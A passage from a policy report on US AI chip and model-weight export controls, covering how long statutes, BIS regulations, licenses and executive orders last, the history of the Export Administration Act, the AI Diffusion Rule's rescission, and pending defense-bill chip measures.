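Taiwan matters even more because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its political status complicates any treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept inspections of chip factories in a similar way without signing any agreement alongside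 China.

The Gulf states take part in the US export control system as customers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The sales suggest that wealthy buyers will accept American terms to get chips, although these terms did not cover safe training. An international agreement could use the same exchange to bring in countries that have money and energy but no chip industry.

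### What the older regimes can do

Four international groups already coordinate export controls, but they are poorly suited to limiting AI. When Wolf testified in 2024, Russia belonged to three of them and could veto changes. The groups' mandates cover weapons of mass destruction, missiles, conventional arms and the technology behind them, and most allies' export laws follow those mandates. Even a willing ally may therefore need a new law to refuse a sale on AI safety grounds.

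The exception is the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons and includes neither Russia nor China. Wolf credits it with adding controls in recent years on DNA design software and on machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids). It could plausibly add controls on AI models that help people make pathogens. Its mandate would not cover a model that might escape human control, and without China it could not set a global limit on computing power.

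*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a new system for AI chips modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group for conventional arms and dual-use technology. Each government would enforce common standards itself, which would be easier for governments to accept than an international licensing body. But the system would be weak as a compute cap, because members of existing groups like Wassenaar decide for themselves whether to approve each sale. If 20 governments each approved a data center that looked harmless on its own, nobody would be responsible for the total compute.

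An older system, COCOM, came closer to what a cap would require. Through this Cold War committee, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc and coordinated decisions on individual licenses. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to keep a running total of chips for each country. But COCOM's members were allies with a common enemy, and a limit that included China would require rivals to review each other's sales.

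Wolf recommends a new regime of like-minded countries that produce the technology. He also wants trade benefits for countries that join and a full-time US envoy to negotiate the regime. He warns that no ally will adopt a control whose only purpose is to help American industry.

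## Are these controls more durable than executive orders?

The 2018 Act is much more durable than an executive order, but most of the controls BIS issues under it are not. Congress gave the Act no expiry date, so the power to control exports lasts until Congress repeals it. BIS decides how to use that power, and since 2025 the government has dropped or suspended several AI-related controls within months of adopting them.

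### Five legal forms

A control on chips or models can take five legal forms.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or two-thirds of both houses | Usually months or years | The 2018 Act, in force since August 2018 |
| Regulation | BIS, or Congress by a vote of disapproval | BIS can stop enforcing it in a day, but formal repeal takes longer | The AI Diffusion Rule, abandoned after four months |
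| License | BIS | A day, with no warning required | Licenses to sell chips to Huawei, which BIS revoked from Intel and Qualcomm in May 2024 |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce Department | A day, with another letter | The order against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days |
| Executive order | The President | A day, with another order | Executive Order 14110 on AI, which lasted less than 15 months |

A President can end a control in any of the last four forms, because the Commerce Secretary and the head of BIS answer to the President. Suppose BIS required companies to test whether their models could help with pathogens before sending the weights abroad, and the next President opposed the rule. On the new President's first day, BIS could announce that it would not enforce the rule. Formal repeal would take longer, because BIS would have to notify two congressional committees, publish the change and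 usually send a draft through White House review, and exporters might ignore the rule for months in the meantime.

Because licenses and letters are usually confidential, outsiders might never learn that a control of either kind had ended.

Some executive orders last a long time. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995, still sets the deadlines and appeals process for license applications. In section 4814 of the U.S. Code, Congress declared only its "sense" that licensing should be consistent with that order. A President could replace the order at any time, as long as the appropriate agencies still took part in licensing decisions. No President has replaced it in 31 years, probably because the departments that gained a say in licensing want to keep it.

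### How the rules outlived their statute

Congress gave the Export Administration Act of 1979 an end date, so members had to agree on a renewal every few years, which they often failed to do.

| The 1979 Act lapsed in | Congress revived or replaced it in | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | 2 months |
| March 1984 | July 1985 | 15 months |
| September 1990 | March 1993 | 2½ years |
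| August 1994 | November 2000 | 6 years |
| August 2001 | August 2018 | 17 years |

The gaps add up to about 27 of the Act's 39 years. Each time, the President used IEEPA to declare the lapse a national emergency and ordered the Commerce Department to keep the rules in force. President George W. Bush's order of August 2001 described unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology as an extraordinary threat. Such an emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, so for 17 years the whole system depended on a renewal notice every August.

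Because the Act needed regular renewal, a dispute over one provision could make the whole Act lapse. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush refused to sign a renewal because Congress had added mandatory sanctions over chemical weapons, and the Act lapsed for more than two years.

The emergency system also weakened enforcement. For years the maximum civil fine under IEEPA was about $10,000 per violation, roughly a tenth of what the 1979 Act allowed for national security violations. Outsiders also questioned which parts of the lapsed Act still applied. One research group sued for license records, arguing that the Act's confidentiality rule had expired with the rest of the Act, but it lost in 2003.

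Congress ended this arrangement in 2018. It defined the Export Administration Regulations to include the rules the Commerce Department had issued under IEEPA, so BIS did not have to issue them again. It also repealed most of the 1979 Act.

This history suggests that political agreement matters more than legal form. Between August 1994 and August 2018, the 1979 Act was in force for only about nine months, but four Presidents from both parties kept the rules in place. They wanted the controls, and the United States had agreed with its allies to control many of the same products. The AI Diffusion Rule had a much stronger legal basis, but the next administration did not want it, and no ally had adopted similar limits.

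### The order and the rule from the Biden years

In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including safety test results. The department collected some information through surveys, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring regular reports. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office.

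Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, so the Commerce Department could have kept asking for the reports. If BIS had finished its rule in time, revoking the order would not have removed the rule from the regulations. BIS would have had to repeal it or publicly decline to enforce it.

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before Trump took office. Sources disagree about whether BIS rescinded the rule or only stopped enforcing it, because it stopped enforcing the rule 18 months before rescinding it.

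1. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department issued a press release saying that it would not enforce the rule. One version said the department had "announced" the rescission and the other said it had "initiated" it.
2. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule connected with its plan to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule. It withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
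3. On May 12, 2026, Congress's auditors concluded in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.
4. On November 19, 2026, BIS published the rule on remote access, which removed most of the Diffusion Rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives its place in the Federal Register.

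Reports that the rule ended in May 2025 are therefore only partly right, because it ended in practice but remained law. While it was still in the regulations, a new head of BIS could have revived it by announcing that enforcement would begin. Since November, BIS has needed to write a new rule to bring it back.

The delay also confused exporters about older controls. The Diffusion Rule had moved an earlier license requirement to a different section of the regulations. That requirement covered chips going to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

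Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that companies had to judge for themselves the risks of not complying. Anyone who sent controlled model weights abroad without a license during those 18 months technically broke the law. A later administration could in theory try to penalize them, though a court would probably consider that unfair because Commerce had publicly said it would not enforce the rule.

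#### What Congress could do about it

Supporters of a control would have little chance of getting a court to make BIS enforce it, because the provision that protects export controls from ordinary lawsuits also protects a decision to abandon them. Senator Elizabeth Warren therefore asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to disapprove them through a special procedure.

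Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, finding that the department had definitively suspended duties that applied to every exporter, so it should have submitted the policy to Congress first. But GAO decided this nearly a year after the press release, and it cannot make an agency enforce a rule. Even if Congress had voted against the policy, Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

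Congress can also overturn safety rules under the Congressional Review Act. If the President signs a resolution disapproving a rule, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. That is harder to reverse than a repeal by BIS, which a later administration can undo with another rule. Safety rules issued late in a presidency would be the most vulnerable, because the next Congress also gets a chance to review them.

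### Reversals on chips, subsidiaries and models

BIS has reversed its chip policy even faster than it removed the Diffusion Rule. In April 2025, the administration restricted certain companies' AI chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The government told Nvidia that the company needed a license to sell the H20, a slower chip designed for China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement would remain for "the indefinite future" and that it expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would get the licenses.

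In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on the H200, whose TPP is more than six times that of the H20. It used a final rule, the same formal process it uses to impose new restrictions.

The reversals matter for safety because they lead buyers and sellers to expect further changes. A company that disliked a testing condition on a chip license could postpone the sale and lobby for a change, especially if it expected the condition to disappear within months. Chip companies can have billions of dollars at stake, which gives them good reason to do this.

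The affiliates rule on subsidiaries of listed companies lasted only six weeks, from September 29 to November 9, 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs, before BIS suspended it under the trade truce with China. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, "absent a future extension," at which point the rule would automatically return to the regulations.

Automatic return gives a suspended control only limited protection, because officials can still act to stop it. BIS did so here by extending the suspension until January 10, 2027. The rule will come back on that date unless BIS extends the suspension again, which probably depends more on relations with China than on how often listed companies buy through subsidiaries.

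The Anthropic order lasted the shortest time, but Commerce got a new safeguard and promises about future models in return for lifting it. A short restriction can therefore have lasting effects, but these depend on the company keeping its promises and on officials caring whether it does. A later administration could ignore the promises without repealing anything.

The power to impose a control survived in all of these cases. BIS could restrict the H20 again at any time under the same sections of the 2018 Act. That lasting power helps an administration that wants safety controls, but does little to protect those controls from an administration that doesn't.

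### What would make a safety control last

#### A duty written by Congress

Congress can remove much of the executive branch's discretion by requiring a control itself. It did this for Iran in April 2024 with the No Technology for Terror Act, part of a foreign aid package. The law requires a license for certain foreign-made goods going to Iran if their makers used listed US technology, which puts a version of the foreign direct product rule into statute. BIS had already written such a rule for Iran in February 2023, after Russia used Iranian drones in Ukraine. Until the law expires in April 2031, a President cannot end the requirement by repealing the BIS rule.

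The 2018 Act contains an older and stricter example. Under section 4813(c), exporters need a license to send certain products to a country if the Secretary of State has determined that its government repeatedly supports terrorism. BIS must notify three congressional committees at least 30 days before issuing such a license. To rescind the determination, the President must either certify that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, or give 45 days' notice and certify that its government has not supported terrorism for six months. Both routes also require assurances about the government's future conduct.

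Congress could write a similar provision for AI. For example, it could require a license to send abroad the weights of any model that government tests show would materially help someone make a biological weapon. To lift the requirement, the Commerce Secretary would have to certify that defenses had improved or that equivalent models were already widely available, and then wait 45 days.

This would make abandoning the control slower and more public, but the duty would begin only after the government had tested a model and made a finding. Officials who opposed the control could avoid testing models, just as a Secretary of State can decline to determine that a government supports terrorism. Congress would also need to set deadlines for the tests.

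A President can also refuse for a time to enforce a statute, even a specific one that the Supreme Court has upheld. In the same 2024 package that included the Iran provision, Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then issued a series of executive orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce it while he negotiated a sale, which took about a year.

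#### Advance notice to committees

Section 4821(c) requires notice to two congressional committees before the EAR is amended. This gives a control little protection, because Congress did not set a minimum notice period or give the committees a vote. The requirement probably does not cover a decision to stop enforcing a rule, since announcing that decision in a press release, as with the Diffusion Rule, does not amend the EAR.

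Notice would protect a control better if Congress added a waiting period and also required notice of decisions not to enforce. A 30-day wait would have given members time to hold a hearing before exporters started relying on the change. The wait could not save a control that a majority of Congress also wanted to end.

#### Allies with the same control

Controls are harder to drop when other governments have adopted them. If BIS stopped requiring licenses for a type of DNA design software, other members of the Australia Group would still control it under their own laws. American officials would also have to explain why they were breaking a commitment. By contrast, nobody abroad had a reason to defend the Diffusion Rule's country allocations.

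Section 4817(c) gives the United States three years to persuade the relevant international group to adopt a control on an emerging technology. If the group doesn't adopt it by then, the responsible agency could reconsider the control. A safety control on AI models would therefore be more secure if the group adopted it in time.

### What the defense bill would write into law

Congress may soon turn several chip controls into statutory duties. The 2018 Act was part of a defense authorization bill, and supporters of stricter controls are trying to add them to another. Senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and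 Senate*, 2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to add three chip measures to the final bill, which they had not released by December 4.

The table compares what these measures and one related bill would fix in law with what they would leave to BIS.

| Bill | Duty or power | What BIS would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Licenses for slower chips, unless Congress blocks them |
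| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to detect whether chips sent abroad have been diverted, within a year of enactment | Which method to use |
| MATCH Act | Requires US controls on allied countries' chipmaking equipment if they have not adopted comparable ones within 150 days | Permission to service restricted machines in China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips and other products | Whether to use the power at all |

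The first three would require BIS to act, while the fourth would only allow it to. Like the failed ENFORCE Act of 2024, the Remote Access Security Act would strengthen BIS's legal position without guaranteeing any controls. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act now also covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers, a limit backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

If Trump signed the defense bill at the end of December, its best-known provision, the minimum ban on Blackwell-class chips, would end in June 2028, about seven months before the next President took office. The law would therefore protect the ban mainly from the current administration, which has used export controls as leverage in negotiations. When Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in September, Senate Democrats publicly pressed him over his dealings with China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls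 debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

Congress can also drop or weaken a proposed statutory duty before it becomes law. Last year Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million fighting it. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act, replacing an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get US permission. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman, argues for leaving chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

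Trump could veto the bill, but vetoing a defense bill is difficult. Congress overrode his veto of one in January 2021.

None of these measures would require anyone to test a model before training or releasing it. The Chip Security Act would do the most for safety because officials need to know where chips are to enforce any limit on computing power. The ban on Blackwell-class chips could keep computing power from one group of developers for 18 months, but it would not limit how fast American companies build.

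### Hard to repeal, hard to correct

The main drawback of fixing a control in a statute is that mistakes last as long as the control. The clearest example is a numerical threshold. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule set the threshold for controlling model weights at 10²⁶ training operations. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations then would have needed only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ by November 2026. In that case, if Congress had put the threshold in a statute, developers could now export equally capable models without a license, and BIS could not lower the threshold.

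Congress can also leave errors uncorrected for years, as it has with the outdated reference to the 1979 Act in IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

BIS can correct its own mistakes much faster than Congress can correct a statute. When BIS's August 2022 letter to Nvidia accidentally blocked work on the H100, the government authorized that work within a week. Under the order against Anthropic, researchers and security teams lost access for only weeks. If a statute had required the cutoff, Anthropic would have had to wait for Congress to act, however minor the original bypass was.

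Statutory deadlines create a smaller version of the problem. Rehman criticizes the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act for giving officials more time than the May 2025 version did, a change she blames on industry pressure. If the bill passes this month, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require tracking. Rehman points out that officials could act before the deadlines, but companies would have a lawful date to plan around.

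Congress could reduce these drawbacks by making the duty permanent and leaving the technical details to BIS. In the pathogen example, Congress would require the license, and BIS would write and revise the test for which models need one. BIS could make the test stricter immediately, but would have to explain any loosening to Congress and wait 45 days. But if BIS set the test too strictly, foreign hospitals and laboratories might have to wait at least 45 days for a harmless model, and longer if officials did not want to defend the change in public.

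An expiry date, like the one in the Iran law, would force Congress to reconsider a control that had become useless or harmful. It would also let opponents end a good control by doing nothing, as happened repeatedly with the 1979 Act. That risk is smaller if the date applies only to the individual control, because BIS could then replace it with a regulation under the 2018 Act.
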